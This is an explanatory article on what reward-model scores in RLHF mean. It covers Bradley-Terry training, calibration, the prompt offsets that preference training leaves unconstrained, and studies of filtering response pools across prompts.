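# What reward-model scores mean and how well they track response quality

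## What a reward model is and how its score is used

A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward score. Developers build one by training a language model on human choices between responses, so that responses people would prefer get higher scores. The best-known use of the score is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. RLHF needs a stand-in for human judgment because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. But people can usually say which of two answers they prefer, and a reward model extends those choices to responses that no person has looked at.

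### From a human choice to a number

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives this prompt as typical of what users sent to OpenAI's models: "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career." Suppose a language model writes two answers, one with five concrete steps and the other with only three vague ones. A labeler (Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for this work) reads both and picks the list of five. The preference dataset then records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but no numerical rating or reason for the choice.

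The labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which is quicker than judging pairs one by one. A ranking of four responses yields 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Ouyang and colleagues collected these rankings for about 33,000 training prompts, some written by labelers and the rest by users.

The model that learns from these records starts life as an ordinary language model. Such a model works through a text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and at each position computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which encodes the text up to that point. Its last layer turns the hidden state into a value for every token in the vocabulary, and those values determine the next word. To make a reward model, developers take this word-prediction layer off and put a linear layer with a single output in its place:

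$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y) + b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $h(x,y)$ the hidden state at the last token, $w$ a list of learned weights and $b$ a learned constant. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the default design. It uses the last token because the model processes text from left to right, so only the hidden state at that position can depend on the whole response.

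A reward model of this kind scores each response separately. During training, the model receives the prompt with one career answer at a time, and the training procedure then compares the two scores.

The term "reward model" also covers outcome reward models, which predict whether an answer is correct, and process reward models, which grade each step of a chain of reasoning. Both learn from right-or-wrong labels instead of choices between responses, so their outputs have a different meaning.

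### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i / (p_i + p_j)$. An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Reward modeling sets each strength to $e^{r}$, which lets the score $r$ be any number, positive or negative:

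$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as a response to $x$. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the gap between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, 2 gives 88 percent and 3 gives 95 percent. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the probability, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same result as scores of −20 and −21.

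Training then looks for the model under which the recorded choices are as probable as possible. It does so by minimizing this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)\Big]$$

- $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the reward model, and $r_\theta$ for the score they produce;
- $D$ is the preference dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over its records;
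- $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one;
- $-\log$ turns a probability into a penalty, which is near zero when the model gave the human choice a high probability and grows without limit as that probability falls.

Before training, the two career answers might get the same score. The model then gives the labeler's choice a probability of one half, and the loss on that record is 0.69. If training raises the chosen answer's score to 2 points above the other's, the loss drops to 0.13. If the chosen answer instead ends up 2 points below, the loss rises to 2.13. The loss pushes the chosen answer's lead upward with strength $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$, which is close to 1 when the pair is badly misordered and below 0.01 when the chosen answer already leads by five points. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs that the model still misorders or barely separates.

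Disagreement between people also keeps score gaps from growing without limit. Ouyang and colleagues' training labelers agreed on 72.6 percent of comparisons. If 73 percent of labelers prefer one answer to another, the best-fitting gap is about 1, however strongly each of them feels. The gap therefore reflects how people's choices split, which is not quite the same as how much better one answer is.

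After training, the reward model can score an answer without human comparisons. A developer can give it a third answer to the career prompt, one that no labeler saw, and get back a number such as 1.8.

### Three uses of the score

The properties a developer needs from the score depend on how it is used. The simplest use is best-of-n selection, in which a language model generates *n* responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, so any order-preserving distortion of the true reward will do. That is enough for best-of-n selection, because the choice depends only on which response scores highest.

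Filtering data, unlike best-of-n selection, requires scores that mean the same thing from one prompt to the next. A developer with a large pool of responses to many prompts may want to keep the best 30 percent as training material, which means comparing responses to different prompts, such as an answer about careers and a story about a bear. Suppose the two career answers score 3 and 1 and two bear stories score 0 and −2. Keeping the top half of the pool keeps both career answers. If we add 4 to both story scores, best-of-n selection still picks the same response for each prompt, but the top half of the pool now consists of one story and one career answer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt (a prompt offset) leaves every comparison within a prompt unchanged but can still change what a filter keeps.

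In reinforcement learning the size of the differences comes into play. The language model in training, which the field calls the policy, writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy's parameters $\phi$ a little. In its basic form the change is

$$\Delta \phi \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\phi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes $y$ in answer to $x$, the gradient $\nabla_\phi$ gives the direction that makes $y$ more probable, and $\Psi$ is a number for how good $y$ was, usually relative to what the policy achieves on average. A positive $\Psi$ makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. A response that beats the average by four points pushes the policy four times as hard as one that beats it by a single point.

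The score also has to compete with a penalty. Leaving out an optional term for keeping up older skills, Ouyang and colleagues trained their policy to maximize the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away from it. They added the penalty to limit overoptimization, in which the reward score keeps climbing after true quality has stopped improving. Multiply every score by ten and both best-of-n selection and filtering return the same responses as before, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward now weighs ten times as much against the penalty. An order-preserving change, harmless for picking the best of several answers, can alter what the policy learns. Razin and colleagues (2025) found something related, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues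 (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, report: how widely a reward model spreads its scores over a policy's responses to a prompt affects how well it works for RLHF, apart from how accurate it is.

### What "response quality" can mean

Whether a score tracks quality depends on what one compares it with, and researchers use at least three yardsticks.

The one closest to the training data is preference, meaning which of two responses to a prompt people choose. Preference is relative, so if both career answers are poor, people still choose one, and the record of that choice doesn't show that both were poor.

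A rating is a judgment of one response on a fixed scale. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to grade the overall quality of each response from 1 to 7, and HelpSteer, a public dataset, has helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. Ratings can show that every response to a prompt is good or that every response is bad. In the part of HelpSteer that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used, 57 prompts have the same rating for all four responses. A preference benchmark can't use those prompts because no response is rated above another, but they are still useful to someone filtering a pool of responses. However, a rating depends on how the rater interprets the scale, and each response in this dataset has only one rater.

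An objective check tests whether a response meets a condition that does not depend on taste. IFEval, a test of instruction following, uses small programs to check whether an answer has the form the prompt requires. Passing is weak evidence about the quality of the rest of the response. An answer can avoid the letter "u", as one of Malik and colleagues' example instructions requires, and still be useless.

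Training on human choices optimizes the score only to predict those choices. Developers often hope the score will also track ratings and checks, but the loss function doesn't guarantee this, so it needs to be tested.

### Pairwise accuracy and RewardBench

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs in which it scores the human-preferred response higher. This measure ignores the size of the score difference, so a difference of 0.01 counts the same as a difference of 10.

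*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark on this measure. It has 2,985 prompts covering chat, harder chat questions with trick answers, safety and reasoning, each with one chosen and one rejected response, so guessing gives 50 percent. Annotators of older preference test sets disagreed so often that accuracy on those sets topped out between 60 and 70 percent. Lambert and colleagues therefore looked for pairs with a verifiable reason for the choice, such as a bug in the rejected code or a factual error in the rejected answer. The "human-preferred" response is often the correct one, so the benchmark partly measures objective correctness rather than preference.

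RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, goes further in that direction. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them real user queries that earlier benchmarks had not used. In five of its six domains, the reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The best model in the paper's results averaged 84.1 percent overall but only 66.3 percent on precise instructions. The sixth domain, Ties, contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. Its grade depends partly on whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right answers.

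How well a high benchmark score predicts good results also depends on how the reward model is used. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-n selection with 16 responses per prompt, and the average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. This strong correlation is unsurprising because both tasks consist of picking the best of several responses to one prompt. In reinforcement learning using PPO with 17 reward models, a very low benchmark score did predict a poor outcome, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some top scorers did badly, mostly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had already reported that among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with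 worse results after RLHF. Neither version of RewardBench compares scores across prompts, so neither shows whether a model is suitable for filtering.

Pairwise accuracy also doesn't show what a particular score means. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Across the tokens that all ten models share, one model's average score was about −30 and another's was about +17, though both ranked in the top twelve on the RewardBench leaderboard at the time. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) note in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* that the meaning of a score is unclear outside a comparison.

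Developers still read single scores when they set a cut-off for a dataset or look into why a response did well in training. They need to know what they can infer about a response from its score alone, and when that score is misleading.

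## What preference training fixes in a score and what it leaves free

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Training on comparisons therefore constrains that difference but not the overall level of the scores, so scores of 4 and 2 give the same loss as −1 and −3. A single score combines the response's standing relative to others for that prompt with an offset that training leaves free, and the score alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

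### Why the loss leaves the level open

Take any reward model $r$ and any function $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. It could be +5 for career questions and −100 for bear stories. Define a new reward model $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. For two responses to the same prompt,

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + c(x) - r(x,y_2) - c(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on this gap, and the loss depends only on that probability, so both are the same for $r$ and $r'$ on every record. Pairwise accuracy and best-of-n selection are also the same, because they depend only on the gap's sign. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give a version of this proof and conclude that the pairwise objective leaves the prompt offset unidentified.

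*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains a familiar result in statistics, that comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant. Analysts fix the constant by convention, for example by making all the scores sum to zero. The paper also notes that a global ranking requires a chain of comparisons between any two items. Shared opponents link all tennis players in this way, so one convention is enough for them. A preference dataset compares only responses to the same prompt, so no chain connects a career answer to a bear story, and each prompt has its own free constant.

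Suppose the two responses to prompt A score 4 and 2, and the two responses to prompt B score −1 and −3. Both gaps are 2, so in each case the model gives the higher-scoring response a 0.88 probability of being preferred. The table shows the effect of adding 5 to both of B's scores, and of doubling all four scores instead. The losses are calculated assuming that 88 percent of people prefer the higher-scoring response.

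| Scores | Prompt A | Prompt B | Predicted probability | Average loss | Responses above a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 2 | −1, −3 | 0.88 | 0.37 | one of A's |
| 5 added to B's scores | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 0.88 | 0.37 | one of A's, one of B's |
| All scores doubled | 8, 4 | −2, −6 | 0.98 | 0.49 | both of A's |

Adding 5 to B's scores leaves the training loss unchanged, but one of B's responses now passes the threshold. Doubling all the scores keeps every ranking, within and across prompts, but raises the loss, because the scores now predict the majority choice much more confidently while 12 percent of people still choose the other response. Halving the scores would also raise the loss, to 0.43. The loss is lowest when the gap matches the split in people's choices, so training constrains the size of gaps.

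This constraint is looser in practice than in the table. Sun and Shen point out that preference datasets typically compare each response with only one other, and only once. If the higher-scoring response won that comparison, widening the gap always lowers the loss on it. The gap stays limited because the network produces similar gaps for similar pairs, and people's choices differ across those pairs. The constraint is also weak for lopsided pairs. Moving a prediction from 50 to 50.5 percent takes a change of 0.02 in the gap, while moving it from 99 to 99.5 percent takes 0.7, so a small error in the probability becomes a large error in the gap. Sun and Shen's bound on the error of learned gaps is also looser for lopsided pairs, and they conclude that annotators should compare responses that are fairly close in quality.

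### Ratings do constrain the level

A developer with ratings can train the score to match them directly, by minimizing the squared difference between score and rating. For $n$ responses to one prompt, let $e_j$ be the score of response $j$ minus its rating, and $\bar e$ the average of these errors. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the loss into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + \bar e^{\,2}$$

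The sum on the right measures how far the score gaps are from the rating gaps, and $\bar e^{\,2}$ measures how far the prompt's average score is from its average rating. Suppose raters gave prompt B's responses a 3 and a 1. Scores of −1 and −3 have the right gap, so the sum is zero, but both scores are 4 points too low, so $\bar e^{\,2}$ is 16. Adding 4 to both scores brings the loss to zero, and adding 5 instead leaves a loss of 1. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same in all three cases.

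Ratings don't fix the prompt offset if training uses only the differences between them, so dropping $\bar e^{\,2}$ makes the offset free again.

### Where the offset comes from

A network trained on comparisons still gives each response a specific number, so its scores have a specific offset for each prompt. In the standard design, the score is $w \cdot h(x,y) + b$. The constant $b$ cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the loss doesn't depend on it, and $b$ keeps its initial value unless an extra penalty is added.

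The term $w \cdot h(x,y)$ can shift all the scores for a prompt, because the hidden state encodes the prompt as well as the response and the same weights $w$ apply to every prompt. Suppose training finds a direction in the hidden states that separates concrete answers from vague ones. If the hidden states for career prompts lie further along that direction than those for stories, whatever the response, all career answers get higher scores. No record in the dataset constrains this difference. It depends on the language model the developers started from, the initial values of the new layer and the course of training, so two networks could have exactly the same loss and quite different offsets.

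These offsets can be large. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that 34 to 64 percent of the score variance in six released reward models lies between prompts, on a dataset where human ratings barely vary between prompts. Although the loss doesn't determine these offsets, they aren't necessarily noise, because the hidden state may well encode something about how good the answers to a prompt tend to be.

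### What a score gap means

If a reward model is calibrated, the gap between two scores has a clearer meaning than either score alone. When the gap is about 2, for example, people prefer the higher-scoring response in 88 percent of pairs. That figure is an average over all pairs with that gap, and the rate can vary among them. The model would still be calibrated if half of the pairs were coding answers, where people preferred the higher-scoring response 98 percent of the time, and the other half were poems, where they did so 78 percent of the time.

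Sun and Shen give one set of assumptions under which the gap has this meaning. Each response has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's utility and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators, and this distribution is the same for every pair. If the difference followed a standard normal distribution instead, a gap of 2 would mean that 98 percent of people prefer the better response, not 88 percent. The amount of disagreement among annotators therefore sets the unit of the score. A gap of 1 is a little over half a standard deviation of that disagreement.

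The assumption that disagreement is the same for every pair is doubtful, because some differences are much harder to notice than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the log odds of a choice as

$$\ell = d + a\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality that a careful reader would find, $a$ is the attention that the annotator gives to it, and $d$ is a habit, such as picking the more familiar format. With no habit ($d = 0$), a quality difference of 0.1 at full attention ($a = 1$) gives the same log odds as a difference of 2 at an attention of 0.05. The choices can't distinguish these cases, however many there are. A gap near zero may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one of them contains a serious error that few annotators spotted. Even finding out which answer is better takes many labels here: by Xing's bound, at least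 324 if the chance of getting it wrong is to be no more than 5 percent.

Information other than the choices themselves, such as response time, can help show how much two options differ. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. Judging angles is very different from judging essays, but annotation platforms could easily record response times.

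### How well calibrated reward models are

Direct measurements are scarce. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, evaluated Bradley-Terry reward models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, leaving out the Ties questions. For each prompt they converted the scores of the four responses into four probabilities of being the best one. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items, does this by dividing $e^{r}$ for each response by the sum over all four. (The formula in the paper divides $r$ itself, which makes sense only if $r$ there means the exponentiated score, since raw scores can be negative.)

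They then computed the expected calibration error by sorting the predicted probabilities into ten bins, taking the difference between the average prediction and the actual frequency in each bin, and averaging the differences, weighted by bin size. If the predictions in one bin average 0.85 and the response is correct 75 percent of the time, that bin's error is 0.10. Thies and colleagues regard an overall error above about 0.1 as high.

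Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate on the benchmark, but the correlation was imperfect, so a developer can't reliably infer one from the other. The correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for math and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence is less informative in math because a small slip can make the whole answer wrong.

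These results are limited evidence about pairwise probabilities. Thies and colleagues plot the errors of only the ten best-calibrated models, so a typical model could be much worse. The benchmark has one correct answer per prompt, so the study compares confidence with correctness, not with how people's choices split. Thies and colleagues also prove that a model can be calibrated about which response is best without being calibrated about pairs, and vice versa. For example, suppose people rank three responses as 1-2-3, 2-1-3 or 3-1-2, equally often. Each response comes first a third of the time, so equal scores give the correct probabilities for the best response. But people prefer response 1 to response 3 two times out of three, while equal scores predict one out of two.

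### Whether one number can represent preferences

Sometimes no set of scores fits people's choices, although we have assumed so far that one does. Nine responses to one prompt form 36 pairs, each with its own preference probability. Nine scores provide only eight adjustable numbers, because adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the predicted probabilities. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as the standard example of preferences that no scores can fit.

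Xing states the exact condition. Let $\ell_{ij}$ be the log odds that people prefer response $i$ to response $j$. Scores that reproduce all the log odds exist if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared responses. For three responses this means

$$\ell_{12} + \ell_{23} + \ell_{31} = 0$$

The condition is necessary because, if scores exist, the sum equals $(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + (r_3 - r_1)$, which is zero. If 60 percent of people prefer response 1 to 2, 60 percent prefer 2 to 3 and 60 percent prefer 3 to 1, each log odds is about 0.41. The sum is then about 1.2, so no scores fit these preferences.

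The condition can fail even when the majorities form a sensible order. In one of Xing's examples, with numbers added here, a careful reader would rank three answers to the career prompt with the detailed one first, the friendly one second and the short one third. The detailed answer's advantages take effort to notice, so only 60 percent of people prefer it to the friendly answer and 60 percent to the short one. The friendly answer's advantage over the short one is easy to see, and 88 percent choose it. The log odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2, and around the cycle they sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2.

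If the dataset has 100 comparisons of each pair, the detailed answer wins 60 + 60 = 120 times and the friendly one wins 40 + 88 = 128 times. When every pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by total wins. It gives the detailed answer a score of about 0.98 and the friendly one about 1.11, with the short answer's score set to 0. The friendly answer ranks first although a majority prefers the detailed answer to each of the others, and more data of the same kind wouldn't change the ranking.

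It is unknown how common such cases are among responses to a single prompt. Xing tested the condition on 15,001 votes covering 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two language models. The part of the log odds that no scores could reproduce made up 4.2 percent of the total, by sum of squares. Sampling noise alone would be expected to produce 2.5 percent, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. The misfit was tiny, at roughly 0.001 bits per vote after a rough correction for noise, and the result weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. The votes also compare whole models and mix many prompts and voters, and mixing can itself create cycles. The result is therefore good evidence that one score per model can't represent that dataset exactly, but only weak evidence about the responses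 a reward model scores.

Bradley-Terry scores can fit people's choices perfectly without measuring quality alone. If people consistently favor a familiar format, scores that fit their choices will be the sum of quality and familiarity.

### When the right order is enough

Best-of-n selection needs little of this precision because only the order of the responses matters. Predicting the winner is easier than predicting probabilities correctly. Sun and Shen call their requirement order consistency, which means that the learned reward must be a strictly increasing function of the true one. They prove that a model that agrees closely enough with noisy annotators will mostly agree with the true order, assuming that annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference in quality is larger.

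A reward model doesn't need the Bradley-Terry loss if only the order of its scores matters. Sun and Shen instead trained an ordinary classifier to predict, from a single response, whether that response won its comparison, and used the predicted log odds of winning as the score. They tested this with best-of-500 selection, using existing reward models in place of human annotators. The classifiers generally selected better responses than Bradley-Terry models did, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong.

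Order consistency isn't enough for every use of a score. A developer who treats a small gap between two scores as a sign of doubt and sends the pair to a human needs calibrated gaps. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps. The policy that maximizes Ouyang and colleagues' penalized objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 2 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by 7.4, and doubling the scores raises that factor to 55. A prompt offset cancels out of this formula because it multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor. A fixed threshold works only if the level of the scores is right, which order consistency doesn't guarantee.

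Sun and Shen define order consistency over any two responses, including responses to different prompts. A reward model that satisfied it would be fine for filtering a pool of responses to many prompts. Comparisons within prompts can't establish this consistency, because adding 5 to all of one prompt's scores can change the order across prompts without changing the loss.

Annotators could instead compare responses to different prompts, such as a career answer and a bear story. Sun and Shen recommend this for another reason, which is that responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so annotators mislabel fewer pairs. In one of their calculations, annotators label 67.5 percent of same-prompt pairs correctly, and doubling the variance in quality raises this to 72.5 percent. Pairing across prompts would double the variance if average quality varied as much from prompt to prompt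 as quality does among responses to a single prompt. In their experiments with 40,000 simulated annotations, cross-prompt pairs produced better reward models than same-prompt pairs, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar.

Comparisons across prompts would also link the prompts and so constrain the offsets, but the experiments don't test whether this helps, because best-of-500 selection only compares responses to the same prompt. The simulated annotators also had an easier job than people would, because a reward model can always compare two scores, even when the difference between them comes partly from its own arbitrary offsets. A person would have to decide what it means for career advice to be better than a story about a bear.

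## Comparing scores across prompts

When a reward model is trained on comparisons within prompts, a response that scores 5 is not necessarily better than a response to a different prompt that scores 3, because the difference may come entirely from the two prompts' offsets. In the reward models researchers have tested, however, prompts with higher average scores do tend to have better responses. The tendency is modest, but in most of these tests a developer filtering a pool of responses got a better set by leaving the offsets in than by subtracting them.

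### The Poolwise protocol

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed Poolwise to measure how well a reward model filters a pool of responses to many prompts. Each response has a reward score and a quality label from another source. The protocol keeps a fixed fraction of the pool (30 percent in the main analysis), choosing the highest-scoring responses regardless of prompt, and averages their quality labels. Random selection would on average give the mean label of the whole pool, and selecting by the labels themselves would give the highest possible average. Poolwise reports accuracy within prompts separately because a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

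The main pool is the validation part of HelpSteer, with four responses to each of 378 prompts and a helpfulness rating from 0 to 4 for each response. Keeping 30 percent of these 1,512 responses leaves 454. The second pool comes from RoSE, a dataset for evaluating summaries, and has eight summaries of each of 500 news articles. Its label measures how much of the key content a summary covers. The third pool has six responses to each of 541 IFEval prompts, and its label is whether a response passes IFEval's automated check.

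Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored all three pools with six public reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2, the Tulu 3 reward model and an older Skywork model were trained on preference pairs. The other three, ArmoRM, URM and DPA, were trained on ratings and have attribute heads, outputs that each score one named quality. The study used their helpfulness heads. The training data for ArmoRM and DPA included HelpSteer data, which may help them on the main pool.

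### How much scores vary between prompts

The between-prompt share of the variance shows how similar the scores are for responses to the same prompt. It is 1 if all responses to a prompt get the same score and scores differ only between prompts, and about 0 if the scores of two responses to the same prompt are no more alike than those of two responses to different prompts.

The six reward models' shares of 0.34 to 0.64 are from HelpSteer2, a later dataset with two responses per prompt. The share for human ratings in that dataset is −0.01, which is zero apart from sampling error. On HelpSteer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured eighteen scorers, including larger and smaller reward models and three language models prompted to give ratings. The eighteen scorers' shares range from 0.45 to 0.65, compared with 0.26 for the human ratings.

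The HelpSteer comparison is uncertain because only one person rated each response. Single raters are inconsistent, which adds variation within prompts and lowers the human share. Correcting for this gives a share between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable one assumes a single rater to be, and the top of that range overlaps with the models' shares. On HelpSteer2, the human share stays near zero after a similar correction. The two datasets differ in where the responses came from, who rated them and how, so this study doesn't show why people's ratings vary between prompts in one dataset but not in the other.

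These figures suggest that the offsets are much too large, and that a developer should subtract them before filtering.

### Subtracting each prompt's average

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this with a method they call reference centering. For each HelpSteer prompt they generated twelve extra responses with two small language models, scored them with the same reward model, and subtracted their average from the score of every response in the pool:

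$$r_{\text{centered}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{1}{12}\sum_{j=1}^{12} r(x, y_j^{\text{ref}})$$

Subtracting the average shifts all of a prompt's scores by the same amount, so the ranking of responses to that prompt doesn't change, but the filtered set became worse for all six models.

| Reward model | Share of the set replaced | Average rating, responses coming in | Average rating, responses going out | Change in the set's average |
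|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 0.50 | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
| Skywork (older) | 0.50 | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| URM | 0.31 | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.15 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.38 | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM | 0.28 | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.13 |
| DPA | 0.23 | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.07 |

The change in the last column is the share replaced multiplied by the difference between the incoming and outgoing ratings. For Skywork-Reward-V2, centering replaced half of the 454 responses:

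$$0.50 \times (2.65 - 3.31) = -0.33$$

On a scale from 0 to 4, random selection gives an average of 2.83 and sorting by the ratings themselves gives 3.73, so the largest possible gain is 0.90. Skywork-Reward-V2 reached 3.27 with its raw scores and 2.94 after centering. That drop of a third of a point removed about three quarters of its advantage over random selection.

The losses came from the choice of prompts. After centering, the models kept 29 to 102 fewer responses from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses, and 28 to 91 more from the third with the worst. How many responses a filter takes from each prompt matters a great deal in this pool. If a developer kept each model's ranking within prompts but used the ratings to decide how many responses to take from each prompt, the average rating would come within 0.06 points of the maximum. That estimate is somewhat optimistic,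 because choosing by the observed ratings also benefits from the raters' errors.

The loss appeared at every kept fraction from 10 to 70 percent. Subtracting only part of the average didn't help either. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used half of the prompts to choose how much to subtract, the best amount was zero for every model, except on one half of the data for Tulu 3. Centering also lowered the pass rate on IFEval for all six models, by 6 to 11 percentage points. The effect was weaker on the news summaries, with clear losses for four models and essentially no change for ArmoRM.

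The problem extends beyond reward models trained on comparisons. In the study, two Claude models prompted for ratings lost 0.10 and 0.22 points after centering. WildReward-8B lost 0.17, even though its developers trained it on signs of user satisfaction to make its scores comparable across prompts.

The reference responses were two to three times as long as those in the pool, so their average score may partly reflect how the reward model treats long answers. References from a third language model gave smaller losses, and the loss for DPA was too small to distinguish from zero.

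### Why subtracting an inflated offset can do harm

The offset between two prompts' scores can be much too large and still have the right sign, in which case removing it can make filtering worse. Suppose two career answers deserve ratings of 4 and 3, and two bear stories deserve 2 and 1. A reward model scores the career answers 7 and 6 and the stories 1 and 0. The averages for the two prompts differ by 6 points in score but only 2 in rating, so the model exaggerates the difference threefold. Keeping the top half by raw score still keeps both career answers, with an average rating of 3.5. If we first subtract each prompt's average, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5 for both prompts, so the filter keeps the better career answer and the better story, and the average rating drops to 3.

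Centering removes real differences in quality between prompts along with the scores' exaggeration of them, and losing the real differences can do more harm than removing the exaggeration does good. The between-prompt share is also a poor guide to how well a model will filter, because an order-preserving change to the scores can change the share without changing which responses are selected.

HelpSteer's prompts differ in how highly people rate their responses, and the offsets partly reflect those differences. Across prompts, a model's average score correlates with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. Part of this correlation comes from the model scoring individual responses accurately, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a stricter test. They compared the model's average score for two of a prompt's four responses with the average human rating of the other two, and the correlation dropped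 to between 0.22 and 0.31. Human ratings of the first two responses predicted human ratings of the other two only slightly better, at 0.38. On HelpSteer2, the same test gave correlations close to zero for both models and people, so a pool like that one has no lasting differences between prompts for the offsets to track.

For the two Skywork models, the prompt-level part of the score was more useful for filtering than the response's standing within its prompt. A predictor that used only the prompt-level part selected responses with average ratings of 3.05 and 3.15, while one that used only the within-prompt standing reached 2.94 and 2.95. Raw scores, which combine both parts, did better than either alone. Fitting separate weights for the two parts brought no clear improvement over raw scores for any of the six models.

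Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested where the variation comes from by scoring every response with a fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", instead of its prompt. A large share of the variation was still between prompts, because responses to the same prompt resemble each other in topic, length and form. But the correlation with human ratings fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The responses alone seem able to produce much of the clustering by prompt, while the information about quality seems to depend on the model having the actual prompt. Some of the drop may come from the fixed instruction being an unusual input for these models.

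### Predicting a prompt's average score in advance

If the offsets were arbitrary from one prompt to the next, nobody could predict them. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tested whether the prompt alone can predict the average score of a language model's responses. They used 4,000 prompts, split equally among coding, math, instruction following and general chat. Five language models wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and three reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss scored them. A separate network converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. A linear formula fitted on half of the prompts then predicted the average score from these numbers.

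For one of the reward models, the formula accounted for 46 to 59 percent of the variation in average scores on the other half of the prompts, depending on which language model wrote the responses. Some of this came from differences between categories, but the formula also accounted for 39 to 49 percent of the variation within general chat and 19 to 34 percent within math.

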